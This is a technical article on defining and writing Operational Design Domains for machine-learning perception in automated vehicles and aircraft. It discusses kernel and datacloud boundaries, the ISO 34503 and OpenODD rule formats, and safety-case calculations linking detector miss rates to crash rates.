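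Established statistical methods can also follow the data. In another comparison, a mixture of Gaussian distributions separated inside from outside points slightly better than the kernels did on all five artificial regions. Christensen and colleagues emphasise that their method involves no random training and gives the same region whatever the order of the records, which the datacloud method may not. They don't claim that it estimates density better.

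The larger test uses neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The next generation of collision avoidance systems needs more memory than current aircraft computers have, so researchers compress the decision rules into networks. One simplified system advises on vertical manoeuvres and another on horizontal ones. Both have a known ODD, so the region derived from recorded flight states can be checked against it directly. Precision is the share of test points admitted by the region that are inside the ODD, and recall is the share of test points inside the ODD that the region admits.

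| System | Recorded points | Test points inside the ODD | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 622,110 | 78.9% | 1.000 | 0.633 |
| Horizontal | 385,925 | 73.8% | 0.995 | 0.655 |

These figures use the most permissive threshold tested. At a threshold of 0.9999, recall falls to 0.558 for the vertical system and 0.406 for the horizontal one. Christensen and colleagues attribute the third missed at the most permissive threshold to parts of the known ODD that the recorded flights never visited. More records from the same flights would probably not help much, because 5,000 randomly chosen points gave the vertical system almost the same precision and recall as all 622,110.

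The known ODD in both systems is a range for each parameter, so engineers who knew those ranges could have written it down without kernels. The near-perfect precision shows that the region rarely extends beyond the true limits, but this part of the test can't show whether the method finds dependencies between conditions.

A further test addresses that by excluding a region of the vertical system's ODD where the aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. Each value is normal on its own, and only the combination is excluded.

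| Boundary | False acceptance in the excluded region |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.547 |
| Kernels | 0.042 |
| Kernels with known outside points | 0.0055 |

The hull admits more than half of the excluded states, the kernels about one in 24 (0.042), and the kernels with outside points about one in 180. Separate ranges would presumably admit nearly all of them, although Christensen and colleagues give no figure. The one-in-180 rate applies to a danger that engineers have already identified and sampled. For a dangerous gap that nobody has noticed, the one-in-24 rate is more relevant, and even that depends on having no records from inside the gap.

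### Using reliability to choose the points

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limitation that their region shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. Dark streets where a fleet often drives get a high affinity even if the detector works badly there.

The clusters could supply the missing information, with images from accepted clusters serving as inside points and images from rejected clusters as outside points. In the driving study, images from the eight reliable clusters would get kernels, and images from the two unreliable clusters would shrink nearby kernels. This is an inference from combining the two methods, and the kernel paper does not test it.

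Engineers should label each image by its cluster, not by whether the detector made an error on it. Otherwise a single miss in a cluster with a 0.1% error rate would leave a hole in the region, while a lucky success in a cluster with a very high error rate would extend it. Clusters that engineers rejected for lack of evidence can also count as outside until more images arrive.

Where an accepted cluster borders a rejected one, inside and outside points can lie very close together. The kernels on the accepted side may then shrink so much that the ODD excludes a strip of acceptable conditions. A higher cap would keep more of the strip but also admit more of the conditions next to it.

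The finished region will not match the accepted clusters exactly, so their error rates don't automatically apply to it. Engineers have to count errors again on independent images that fall inside the new boundary. The kernels also don't account for how reliable each accepted cluster is, so a cluster with thousands of images and an error rate just under the limit may get a wider boundary than a small cluster with hardly any errors.

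Weather labels are awkward for both kernels and dataclouds because both methods need distances. In the aircraft test, Christensen and colleagues number the system's previous advisories and treat the differences between the numbers as distances. That may be reasonable for similar advisories, but not for types of weather. Some numerical measurements also need care, since their kernels treat headings of 179° and −179° as far apart although they differ by only two degrees. For a driving ODD, engineers could draw a separate region for each combination of labels and use kernels only for measurements such as brightness, but each region would have fewer records.

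### Data that a boundary puts on the wrong side

A boundary only sorts conditions into inside and outside, and mistakes in the data or in the list of conditions put some records on the wrong side. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) name these cases in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. Their example is a model used during take-off, whose ODD covers Mach numbers (speed relative to the speed of sound) from 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from sea level to 15,000 feet.

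| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination the system must handle | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | A combination of limits that won't occur in use | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
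| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Data inside the ODD only because of an error | The same record with its altitude entered as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Data inside the ODD only because its description omits a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

The category depends on which part of the system the ODD belongs to. The software around the model has a wider ODD, which reaches down to 1,300 feet below sea level, but there is too little take-off data from such low altitudes to train the model. Mach 0.1 at sea level is therefore an edge case for the model but nominal for the surrounding software. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper on vision-based landing, also notes that the limits of a whole system don't always match the limits of its data.

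The same paper adds that engineers often turn to machine learning precisely because they can't specify the operating conditions fully.

Inliers are a particular problem for a method that builds its region from recorded points, because a mistaken record gets a kernel like any other. The row that Salvi and colleagues print, labelled "daytime" with a brightness of 18.16, may be an inlier. If such a row counted as an accepted point, the ODD would admit daytime scenes that are almost black. An isolated mistake gets a narrow kernel and does little harm, but a mistake among many correct records is hard to find. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing the value with an independent source, which here could be a clock.

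No boundary, whatever its shape, can exclude a novelty that looks normal in the recorded conditions. For example, unlit streets can fall inside a cluster called "rain at night" if street lighting was not recorded. Kaakai and colleagues note that a monitor may not detect such data either, since the missing parameter would have been included if it could be measured. They therefore put most of the effort into finding the right parameters during development.

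Some outliers belong inside the ODD. Heavy cargo aircraft, for example, can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so if the system is meant for them, the specified limit is too low and the ODD has to extend to about Mach 0.5. Kaakai and colleagues want engineers to review outliers found in service for this reason. A driving team could likewise review the conditions in which its vehicles often leave the ODD, but it would need to measure the detector's error rate in those conditions before moving the boundary.

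Engineers use edge and corner cases to test a system at its limits. These cases are easy to list when the ODD is a box of ranges, but a region with a curved boundary has no corners. With kernels, engineers could instead test conditions whose affinity is just above the threshold, where the ODD has the least support from recorded data.

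## Writing the boundary as rules people can read

Software can check a vehicle's conditions against a region built from thousands of recorded points, but a person can't read such a region. People have to make decisions with an ODD, so engineers usually write it as a short list of rules. The rules rarely match the original boundary exactly, so the engineers have to choose where the two will differ.

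The concept paper for OpenODD, ASAM's format for writing ODDs, collects requests from likely readers. A development engineer needs clear criteria for detecting that the vehicle is leaving its ODD. A test engineer has to decide whether a test scenario lies inside the ODD and whether any rules contradict each other. A safety engineer wants to derive a list of dangerous situations, and a road operator wants to warn vehicles whose planned route will probably take them outside their ODD. ISO adds the city council that writes an ODD into a tender and the dispatcher who has to know the ODD's limits to use the vehicle safely.

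Some of these readers, such as dispatchers, make decisions before the vehicle sets off. They can look up the sunset time and the weather forecast, but they can't know how bright a camera image will be until the camera takes it. A brightness limit therefore suits the onboard software but is nearly useless for planning a night's routes. ISO allows ODDs with different levels of detail for different readers, so a team could give dispatchers a coarser rule such as "no unlit streets at night". The coarser rule should exclude every condition the detailed rule excludes. Otherwise dispatchers will send vehicles to places where the automated function has to switch off.

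### Include, exclude and conditional statements

An ODD in the ISO 34503 format consists of inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements. An inclusion puts a condition inside the ODD and an exclusion takes one out. A conditional statement makes a limit depend on another condition. In an example from ISO, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also include a duration, such as heavy rain for no more than two minutes.

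ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute, and engineers must define the attributes so that the vehicle can detect whether it is still inside its ODD. BSI (2025) has turned its older catalogue, PAS 1883, into a guide to the ISO standard, with further explanation of the grammar and more examples.

Shakeri reduces each statement to an attribute, a comparison and a value, such as "road type = motorway". Even a statement this simple can change meaning when it is turned into a formula. His written example allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but his formula requires a speed below 60, so only the written version permits exactly 60 km/h.

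An ODD that includes an attribute also includes everything beneath it in ISO's catalogue, so one that simply includes rain includes downpours. If the vehicle can handle only light rain, the engineers have to state that limit, which ISO puts at 2.5 mm/h. Including a zone, such as a city centre, likewise includes everything in it unless another statement excludes something.

The definition mode determines whether attributes that the rules don't mention are inside the ODD. In its concept paper, ASAM calls the mode permissive if they are inside and restrictive if they are outside. ASAM warns that a permissive ODD with no rule about lane width would allow lanes 1.5 metres wide, too narrow for an ordinary car.

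Engineers can set the mode for the whole ODD or for single attributes, as Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) supports only restrictive definitions for now. A restrictive definition is the better choice for an ODD derived from measurements, at least for attributes that affect perception, because nobody has measured the detector's reliability in the conditions left out. Neither mode helps with an attribute that is missing from the catalogue.

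### The specification derived from driving images

Salvi and colleagues turned their ten dataclouds into a specification with three inclusions and two conditional exclusions. In plain words, it reads:

| Statement | Applies to | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Include | Weather | clear, snowy, overcast, partly cloudy |
| Include | Scene | city street, highway |
| Include | Time of day | daytime, dawn or dusk, night |
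| Exclude, on a clear city street at night | Brightness, contrast, clearness | 18.167, 2.18, 0.12 |
| Exclude, on an overcast city street in the daytime | Brightness, contrast, clearness | 111.2, 3.284, 0.48 |

The weather line leaves out rain and fog, probably because no accepted prototype had either label. Salvi and colleagues don't give a reason, and they don't report that the detector fails in rain. A regulator reading the list can't tell whether rain and fog were tested and rejected or never assessed. A short comment beside the line would have made this clear.

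It is also unclear whether the vehicle may drive in rain. Salvi and colleagues chose the "default" mode, which they say requires a monitor for the conditions that the specification includes or excludes. They don't explain what happens to conditions it doesn't mention. They probably meant rain to be outside the domain, since the inclusions would be pointless in permissive mode. But a reader who assumed permissive mode would let the vehicle drive in rain and fog.

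The scene line has only two of the dataset's six scene labels. The time-of-day line has all three labels, so it restricts nothing.

The three inclusions allow 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations of weather, scene and time of day. The eight accepted clouds have one prototype each, so at least 16 combinations have no accepted prototype. For example, the ODD includes a snowy highway at night, but the only snowy prototype with published details is a city street in the daytime. Some images of combinations without an accepted prototype may still belong to accepted clouds, but the specification doesn't show whether they do.

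The exclusions are the weakest part because each gives a single point. Read literally, the first applies only at a brightness of 18.167, so a reader can't tell whether a street with a brightness of 19 is inside the ODD. Almost no image will match all three numbers to the last decimal. The study reports that 87% of the validation images fall inside the ODD, but not how it applied the exclusions to get that figure.

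Salvi and colleagues evidently meant more than the exact point, since their text prohibits operation when the scores belong to the prototype's cloud. The membership formula could supply an edge. If engineers count a condition as belonging when its membership is at least *c*, the cloud extends from its prototype to a distance of

d = σ √(1/*c* − 1)

Suppose only brightness mattered and the cloud's width σ were 8, an invented figure. With *c* at 0.5, the rule would exclude brightness values from about 10 to 26. With *c* at 0.1, it would exclude every value up to about 42. The specification gives neither σ nor *c*, so two teams could build very different monitors from the same text.

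The exclusion also depends on a fragile label. If an annotator marks the same dark street "partly cloudy" instead of "clear", the exclusion no longer applies and the street is back inside the ODD. The only row printed in the study, a dark image labelled "highway" and "daytime", is inside the ODD for the same reason.

The specification also groups the three image scores under the name "visibility", which would mislead readers because most people would take it to mean a distance in metres. It gives no formula for the scores and doesn't name a camera, so another team couldn't reproduce them. It has no rule about blur, although the software recorded whether each image was blurry.

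Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that a single prototype may represent its conditions poorly. They call this specification uncertainty, attribute it to sampling error, and recommend larger labelled datasets, further testing and additional safeguards such as their runtime monitor. A larger dataset would locate the centre of a cluster more precisely, but the centre does not define a boundary, so the engineers would still have to choose a range.

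### Replacing a point with a range

A readable version of the first exclusion could be "exclude city streets at night when image brightness is below 35". This drops the fragile weather label. It also sets no lower limit on brightness, because there is little reason to trust the detector again when the street gets even darker.

The number 35 comes from the invented data below, which represent 4,000 independent images of city streets at night. The error limit is 2%. The last two columns show the result for each band if the ODD excludes everything darker than that band.

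| Brightness | Images | With a miss | Miss rate in band | Night images lost | Miss rate in images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15 | 200 | 24 | 12% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 15 to 25 | 300 | 18 | 6% | 5% | 1.4% |
| 25 to 35 | 500 | 15 | 3% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| 35 to 45 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 25% | 0.7% |
| 45 and above | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 50% | 0.5% |

The average miss rate over the images kept is below 2% in every row, even with no exclusion, so it can't be used to choose the edge. The miss rate in the band just inside the edge is more informative. Starting at 25 admits streets where the detector misses something in 3% of images. Starting at 45 excludes 1,000 images in which the detector does well enough, along with a quarter of the city's night driving. At 35, the darkest band kept has a miss rate of 1%, with a 95% upper bound of about 1.7%. The engineers would then have to confirm the edge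 on new images, because they used these to choose it.

A second condition can recover some of the driving that the first one excludes. If the detector performs adequately on dark images with good contrast, the rule could exclude brightness below 35 only when contrast is also below, say, 2.6. The rule is still readable, but fewer images support each part of it. Joining the conditions with "or" instead of "and" would exclude far more streets.

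### Reading rules off a decision tree

A decision tree gives ranges without this extra step, because every division in it is already a limit. To turn a rejected leaf into a rule, engineers follow the path from the top of the tree and join the tests with "and". An invented path might be:

1. The time of day is night.
2. Brightness is below 60.
3. The scene is a city street.
4. Brightness is below 34.7.

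The fourth test makes the second unnecessary, which leaves "exclude city streets at night when brightness is below 34.7". Rounding up to 35 makes the rule easier to remember and slightly more cautious. If two leaves from the same division are both rejected, one rule can cover both. Salvi and colleagues trained a decision tree on the same images to compare it with their runtime monitor, but took the written ODD only from the dataclouds.

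A large tree is no more readable than a cloud, because few people would check hundreds of rules carefully. Engineers can limit the tree's depth, which merges some bad conditions with good ones, or keep a detailed boundary for the vehicle and write a simpler one for people.

A small tree can also turn a boundary that people can't read, such as a kernel region, into readable rules. The engineers mark each recorded condition as inside or outside the region, grow a tree that predicts these marks, and read the rules off its paths. Salvi and colleagues caution that such simple models only approximate the complex ones they replace, so the engineers need to count how often the rules and the region disagree on new records. Suppose the region contains 8,000 of 10,000 conditions, and the rules admit 7,600 of those plus 100 of the 2,000 outside it. The 400 lost conditions reduce availability, while the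 100 extra ones could be dangerous and deserve a closer look. If the vehicle follows the rules, its safety evidence has to come from everything the rules admit, including those 100.

### Limits in a regulation

Official limits on automated driving can be much shorter than a derived specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri use two requirements from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. The system may operate at up to 130 km/h, and at that speed it must have a forward detection range of at least 150 metres. Each manufacturer writes the ODD of its own system within these limits. A driver can check the speed limit on the speedometer, but checking a brightness of 18.167 requires the right camera and software.

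Eichenseer and colleagues compared the 150 metres with what a vehicle's sensors achieved in a driving simulator.

| Sensors | Range by day | Range at night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 204.8 m | 135.0 m |
| Camera and lidar | 204.8 m | 193.4 m |

The camera alone falls 15 metres short at night, so they add a rule that the system "shall not operate at nighttime up to speed of 130 km/h". Readers can follow the reasoning from the requirement to the measurement to the rule, which they cannot do for the overcast street excluded in the study by Salvi and colleagues. An engineer who adds a lidar also knows that the rule can be removed.

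The wording is still poor because, read literally, it bans night driving at every speed up to 130 km/h. The regulation sets different minimum ranges for different speeds, so 135 metres might be enough for a slower vehicle, and a lower speed limit at night might replace the ban. The night scenes also had no light source, so the result may not apply to a lit motorway. The rule could instead read "On unlit roads at night, with the camera alone, drive no faster than the speed for which 135 metres is sufficient". This is longer but allows more driving. The final rule would state that speed as a number.

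### Several small ODDs

Engineers can also keep rules short by dividing the domain into micro-ODDs, each describing a few closely related conditions. The vehicle may operate when its conditions satisfy any one of them. ASAM allows a driving feature only one ODD, so in its terms these are parts of an ODD. But its concept paper provides for combining several ODDs into a wider one, and the development engineers in the paper ask for sub-areas in which different levels of automation are safe.

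The three accepted clouds with published prototypes show the advantage of micro-ODDs. Their prototypes are an overcast city street at dawn or dusk, a clear city street in the daytime and a snowy city street in the daytime. Three micro-ODDs allow only these combinations, whereas separate lists of weather and time of day allow six, including an overcast city street in the daytime, which is the prototype of one of the two unreliable clouds. The lists then need an exclusion for that combination.

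Small domains also have drawbacks. A vehicle crosses their edges more often, and entering any gap between two neighbours counts as an ODD exit. If one micro-ODD ends at a brightness of 60 and the next begins at 62, a passing cloud could switch the function off for a few seconds. Each micro-ODD also needs enough independent images, which are hard to collect for rare conditions. Engineers should probably merge neighbours wherever the detector is reliable in both and in the conditions between them.

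### OpenODD, the machine-readable form

Test software and vehicles need rules in a form they can process. ASAM (2025) released OpenODD 1.0.0 as a free download on 3 April 2025. OpenODD defines a common data model for catalogues of conditions and for rules that include or exclude them. Engineers can write the catalogues and rules in YAML (a plain text format for structured data), in spreadsheets, or in ASAM's existing language for test scenarios, and can translate an ODD from one form to another. A regulator could therefore read a table with the same content as the file a simulator loads.

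At an ASAM seminar in 2026, Andreas Richter of Volkswagen described how MOIA America, the group's autonomous-mobility affiliate, is implementing OpenODD, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

The earlier concept paper proposed two syntaxes, one of which resembles a database query. In it, the range rule with the invented limit could look like this:

```
DETERMINE dark_street WHEN (time_of_day = night) AND (brightness < 35)
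UNSUITABLE dark_street WHEN (scene = city_street)
```

ASAM requires software that evaluates such rules to return true or false for every possible combination of conditions, even when the underlying situation is uncertain or fuzzy. Someone therefore has to choose a datacloud's edge before the datacloud can be written into an OpenODD file. The concept paper also recommends limits that describe sets of values, and notes that restricting an attribute to one specific value rarely makes sense in an ODD, but both exclusions in the driving study restrict an attribute in this way.

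A format can't prevent such mistakes, since "brightness = 18.167" is a valid condition. But once the rules are in a file, engineers can run them on every recorded image and see which images each rule removes, so they would notice an exclusion that removes none. After retraining the detector, they can also compare two versions of an ODD and list the test scenarios that have moved in or out.

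## From the written domain to a safety claim about the vehicle

A dispatcher can learn from a written ODD where a vehicle may rely on its detector, but not how often the vehicle will crash there. Engineers address that question in a safety case, where they break the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into smaller claims until test results or other evidence can support each one.

Every claim in the argument applies to a specific ODD. A claim of one crash per million hours may be true on dry motorways but false once the ODD includes fog, so the figure means little until engineers have fixed the ODD. Test results that support the claim for a narrow ODD can refute it for a wider one.

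Claims about a whole vehicle are hard to connect with claims about its detector. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link* that earlier safety case templates left out this connection or gave few details. One template includes two sample claims, that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but it doesn't show how a better or worse detector would change the number of crashes.

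### From a missed car to a crash

Salay and colleagues fill the gap with a template called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). Its top claim concerns a randomly chosen moment of driving inside the ODD. The probability that a misperception causes a crash at that moment must stay below a chosen limit. Engineers then divide up the limit:

1. They take the hazardous situations from the vehicle's hazard analysis, such as waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and give each a share of the limit. They keep another share for situations missing from the list.
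2. For each situation, they estimate how often it occurs, how often perception fails dangerously in it, and how often such a failure ends in a crash. The product must not exceed the situation's share.
3. They split the dangerous failures by operating condition, such as rain or crowded streets.
4. They work out how the error rate on single images determines the rate of dangerous failures.

Suppose the left turn accounts for one moment in 1,000, perception fails dangerously in one of every 10,000 such turns, and half of those failures end in a crash. The product is 0.001 × 0.0001 × 0.5, or 5 × 10⁻⁸.

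The fourth step is necessary because a vehicle that fails to detect an oncoming car in one image will often detect it in the next. A dangerous failure usually requires a pattern of errors, such as a long run of misses, or repeated errors in the oncoming car's position that lead to a wrong estimate of its speed.

If engineers overlook a dangerous pattern, the product will be too low. ISCaP therefore includes a separate claim that every crash caused by misperception in the situation involves one of the listed patterns. Engineers can test this by simulating random drives and checking that every crash contains such a pattern.

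Overlooked situations are harder to deal with. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US catalogue of crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and basing the share held back on the remaining 0.6%. They note that this assumes automated vehicles crash in the same situations as human drivers, which could easily be wrong.

Every step above the evidence is arithmetic, so an assessor who doubts one input can change it and recalculate the top claim. Engineers can also work down from a required crash limit to the error rate their detector must achieve. The top claim assumes that the rest of the vehicle works as designed, so a camera that sometimes fails needs its own term in the calculation.

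### Adding up the accepted clusters

The clusters come in at the third step. If *e*ₖ is a cluster's exposure, the share of operation that takes place in it, and *r*ₖ is its error rate, the error rate across the ODD is

*R* = Σ *e*ₖ *r*ₖ, summed over the accepted clusters

Every moment of driving must belong to exactly one cluster, or the sum counts some of it twice. Engineers who use overlapping dataclouds therefore have to assign each image to a single cloud before computing the sum.

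The table takes the upper bounds calculated earlier for four example clusters and adds invented exposures.

| Cluster | Exposure | Upper bound on error rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 0.36% | 0.29% |
| Light rain | 12% | 1.74% | 0.21% |
| Rain at night | 6% | 2.47% | 0.15% |
| Fog | 2% | 14.9% | 0.30% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.94% |

Fog makes up 2% of the driving and almost a third of the total, largely because the engineers had only 40 foggy images and the bound is correspondingly high. (Each bound has 95% confidence on its own, so the total has less.)

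Dropping fog from the ODD lowers both the error rate and the availability, the share of time in which the vehicle can use the automated function. The remaining products add up to 0.65%. Their exposures add up to only 98%, however, and a claim about driving inside the ODD needs exposures that add up to 100%. Engineers therefore divide the sum by the share of driving they kept:

*R* inside the ODD = Σ *e*ₖ *r*ₖ / Σ *e*ₖ

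| Clusters in the ODD | Availability | Sum before rescaling | Error rate inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 100% | 0.94% | 0.94% |
| All but fog | 98% | 0.65% | 0.66% |
| Clear day and light rain | 92% | 0.50% | 0.54% |
| Clear day only | 80% | 0.29% | 0.36% |
| All but clear day | 20% | 0.65% | 3.3% |

Rescaling hardly matters when the engineers drop only fog, but the last row shows why they can't skip rescaling. Every product is positive, so dropping any cluster lowers the unscaled sum. A team could therefore appear to make its vehicle safer by excluding clear days from the domain, even though the rescaled rate more than triples when it does so.

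An operator could still use the unscaled sum to predict how many errors the function will make in a year, because it gives the errors per image over all of the fleet's driving, including the hours when the function is off.

Removing a cluster lowers the rate inside the ODD only if the cluster's rate is above the current average. Teams that need to reduce risk should start with the worst cluster, because removing it gives the largest reduction for each hour of availability lost. Removing fog reduces availability by 2 points and the rate by 0.28 points, while removing light rain last reduces availability by 12 points and the rate by only 0.18.

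When the ODD excludes fog, a human drives the journeys through fog instead, or the operator cancels them. The safety case for the automated function doesn't count crashes by that human driver, so excluding fog can improve the safety case without making the roads safer if people drive worse in fog than the vehicle would have.

A low total can also hide one unacceptable cluster, just as a cluster's average can hide unlit streets. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that meets its overall limit for overlooking people on a railway track but misses people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows, and concludes that each group has to meet the limit separately. An ODD likewise needs an error limit for every cluster as well as one for the total.

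### Estimating the exposures

Wrong exposures distort the total even if every error rate is right, just as the wrong mix of drizzle and downpours distorts the error rate within a cluster. In an example from Wiesbrock, two testers measure accuracies of 94% and 86% for the same classifier because one tests it on nine times as many cats as dogs and the other does the reverse.

Salvi and colleagues use each cloud's share of their BDD100K images as its exposure, although the dataset's mix of conditions is unlikely to match any particular fleet's driving. A kernel region contains no exposures. Christensen and colleagues count how often each recorded condition occurred, but only as supporting evidence, and the counts don't affect the region's shape.

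Salay and colleagues suggest outside sources, such as weather bureaus for rain and sales statistics for the colours and shapes of vehicles. These sources usually give the frequency of one condition at a time, but the sum requires the frequencies of combinations. If it rains during 10% of driving and 30% of driving takes place at night, the exposure to rain at night could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. It is 3% only if rain is equally common by day and by night.

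A table listing the frequency of every combination of conditions quickly becomes too large to maintain. Adding one more category of rain would mean revising every entry that depends on rain. Wiesbrock proposes that engineers specify only how common each value of a single condition is, such as the share of driving in strong wind, and how one condition depends on another, using a function with a few parameters. Software then calculates the frequencies of all the combinations as a Bayesian network, a model that builds a joint probability from conditional ones. When an engineer adds a category, the software recalculates the rest.

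The functions are still assumptions, and engineers need to compare them with recorded driving. But the model makes the assumptions visible, so before anyone runs a test, a customer can object that the share of night driving is too low.

The model also covers rescaling for a narrower ODD, in which the software keeps only the combinations that satisfy the ODD's rules and scales their probabilities to add up to 1. Engineers can reuse old test results in the same way by weighting each class of images by its frequency in the intended domain instead of the test set. This works only if the tests include every combination that matters, and reweighting adds no evidence. If a fleet moves to a coast where fog makes up 10% of driving, the fog term becomes five times as large but still rests on the same 40 foggy images.

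Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone can systematically divide the conditions until each class has a uniform failure rate, and recommends making the classes as fine as practical.

Exposures can also depend on the hazardous situation. Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat lighting as independent of whether the vehicle is crossing an intersection. But rain that reduces visibility is more common when the road is slippery, so a weather bureau's figure for rain would be too low for situations on slippery roads. For situations that last, such as following another car, engineers may need to know what share of the time they take up as well as how often they begin, but the 2021 version of ISCaP covers only how often they begin.

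Exposures estimated from a sample also have sampling error. Salay and colleagues cautiously use an upper bound for each exposure, so the total can slightly exceed 100%. In their example, the two exposures are 97.3% and 4.3%.

### A stopped car every 500 metres

Salay and colleagues demonstrate ISCaP on a vehicle that approaches a stopped car in a small city at up to 40 km/h. They assume this happens at every intersection, that is, once every 500 metres. The vehicle processes ten frames a second and covers 1.11 metres per frame, so the chance that a given frame ends such an encounter is 1.11/500, or about 0.0022.

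Missing the car once is harmless because a tracker remembers detected objects. It loses the car only after nine consecutive misses. From a physical model and simulations, Salay and colleagues calculate that the vehicle can then crash if it stops braking for another 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses. An encounter lasts at most 55 frames, and if misses are independent with probability *p*, the chance of 14 or more is

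Σ C(55, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 14 to 55

The estimate of *p* comes from running a lidar-based detector on a public dataset recorded in daylight and clear summer weather. Scenes counted as crowded if they had more than ten objects within 40 metres.

| Scene | Frames | Car ahead missed | 99% upper bound | Chance of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
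| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The two chances, weighted by the upper bounds on exposure, add up to about 10⁻⁴ per encounter. Multiplying this by 0.0022 gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, assuming that every dangerous pattern ends in a crash. At ten frames a second, that is about one crash in 125 hours. Salay and colleagues don't convert the rate to hours.

Crowded scenes are less than 5% of the driving but contribute 89% of the calculated risk, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them. This is because the sample has only 67 frames, so the upper bound on the miss rate is more than twice the observed rate, and the requirement of 14 misses greatly magnifies the difference. If many more images confirmed a miss rate of 4.5%, the chance of 14 misses in a crowded scene would fall from about 2 × 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷. For this vehicle, collecting images of crowded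 streets might improve the safety case more than improving the detector would.

Salvi and colleagues reuse the stopped-car situation for their camera-based detector and the eight accepted clouds. They multiply the misperception rate, the frequency of stopped cars and the crash rate:

0.23185 × 0.0022 × 1 = 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame

A vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour at this speed, so the result corresponds to about 18 crashes an hour, or 23% of the 80 stopped cars the vehicle meets in that time. Salvi and colleagues don't convert the result to an hourly rate. They leave the numerical limit to the user and the verdict to a safety expert.

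No expert would accept 18 crashes an hour, but the figure is weak evidence about the real vehicle. Salvi and colleagues describe the same tracker and the same 14 misses, now stating that the first nine are consecutive, but they leave the tracker out of the calculation. They use the miss rate for single images directly in the product, so every missed frame counts as a crash.

Neither study calculates how the 14 misses would affect this result, but the published numbers are enough to attempt the calculation. The effect depends almost entirely on how misses in neighbouring frames are related.

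| Assumption | Chance of a crash per stopped car | Crashes at 80 stopped cars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, and only one run of 14 frames matters | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | one in 10 million hours |
| Independent misses, with 14 in a row anywhere in 55 frames | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | one in 300,000 hours |
| One miss means the detector misses the car in every frame | 0.23 | 18 an hour |
| Independent misses, with any 14 in 55 frames counted as a crash | 0.40 | 32 an hour |

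The first figure is 0.23185¹⁴. The last follows the rule Salay and colleagues use, under which the 14 misses don't have to be consecutive. That rule is cautious, since the tracker bridges short gaps, and it works well for a detector that misses 5% of cars. At 23%, the detector would miss the car in about 13 of 55 frames on average, so many ordinary encounters count as crashes under this rule.

The detector's errors across frames are almost certainly partly dependent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that independence is wrong for unusual cars, because a detector that fails to recognise one in the first frame will probably keep failing. Even a few such cars would dominate the result. If the detector never recognises 1% of stopped cars, the vehicle hits almost one an hour, however reliably it detects the others.

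To settle the question, engineers would need to measure how long runs of misses last in labelled videos of vehicles approaching stopped cars. The labelled images in the driving study each come from a different video, so they contain no information about runs. Better clusters would not help, because a cluster's error rate would still be a rate for single images.

The 0.23185 input is also doubtful, because the detector made a hazardous miss only about 0.5% of the time in the validation images inside the ODD. The two rates would be compatible if roughly one image in 50 had a stopped car in the marked region ahead of the vehicle and the higher rate applied only to those images, but the study doesn't report how many images had one. With 0.5% in place of 23%, the same multiplication would give about one crash every two and a half hours.

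Salvi and colleagues expect hazardous misses inside the ODD to stay below the calculated 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, but the observed 0.5% is about ten times higher. The validation images can neither refute nor confirm the calculation, because it includes a factor of 0.0022 for how rarely the vehicle meets a stopped car, and the images weren't selected to match that frequency.

The exposures may also need rescaling. The printed formula divides each cloud's size by the total number of images, including those in the two excluded clouds, and the study contains no mention of a later correction. About 87% of the validation images fall inside the written ODD. If the eight clouds have a similar share of the training images, the rate inside the ODD is 0.23185/0.87, or 0.27, and the estimate rises from 18 crashes an hour to 21. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about runs of misses, but it makes the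 estimated crash rate too low.

### What standards and regulators ask of an ODD

Salay and colleagues take their hazardous situations from the kind of hazard analysis described in two road vehicle standards, ISO 26262 on functional safety and ISO 21448 on the safety of the intended functionality. This analysis is still necessary with a derived ODD. Clusters of images can show that a detector misses cars on dark streets, but someone has to work out that missing a stopped car is dangerous and missing a parked one in a side street usually isn't. ISO 26262 distinguishes four levels of severity, while ISCaP treats every crash alike. To cover several levels, Salay and colleagues suggest parallel versions of the argument, since the number of misses that leads to a crash may fall as speed rises.

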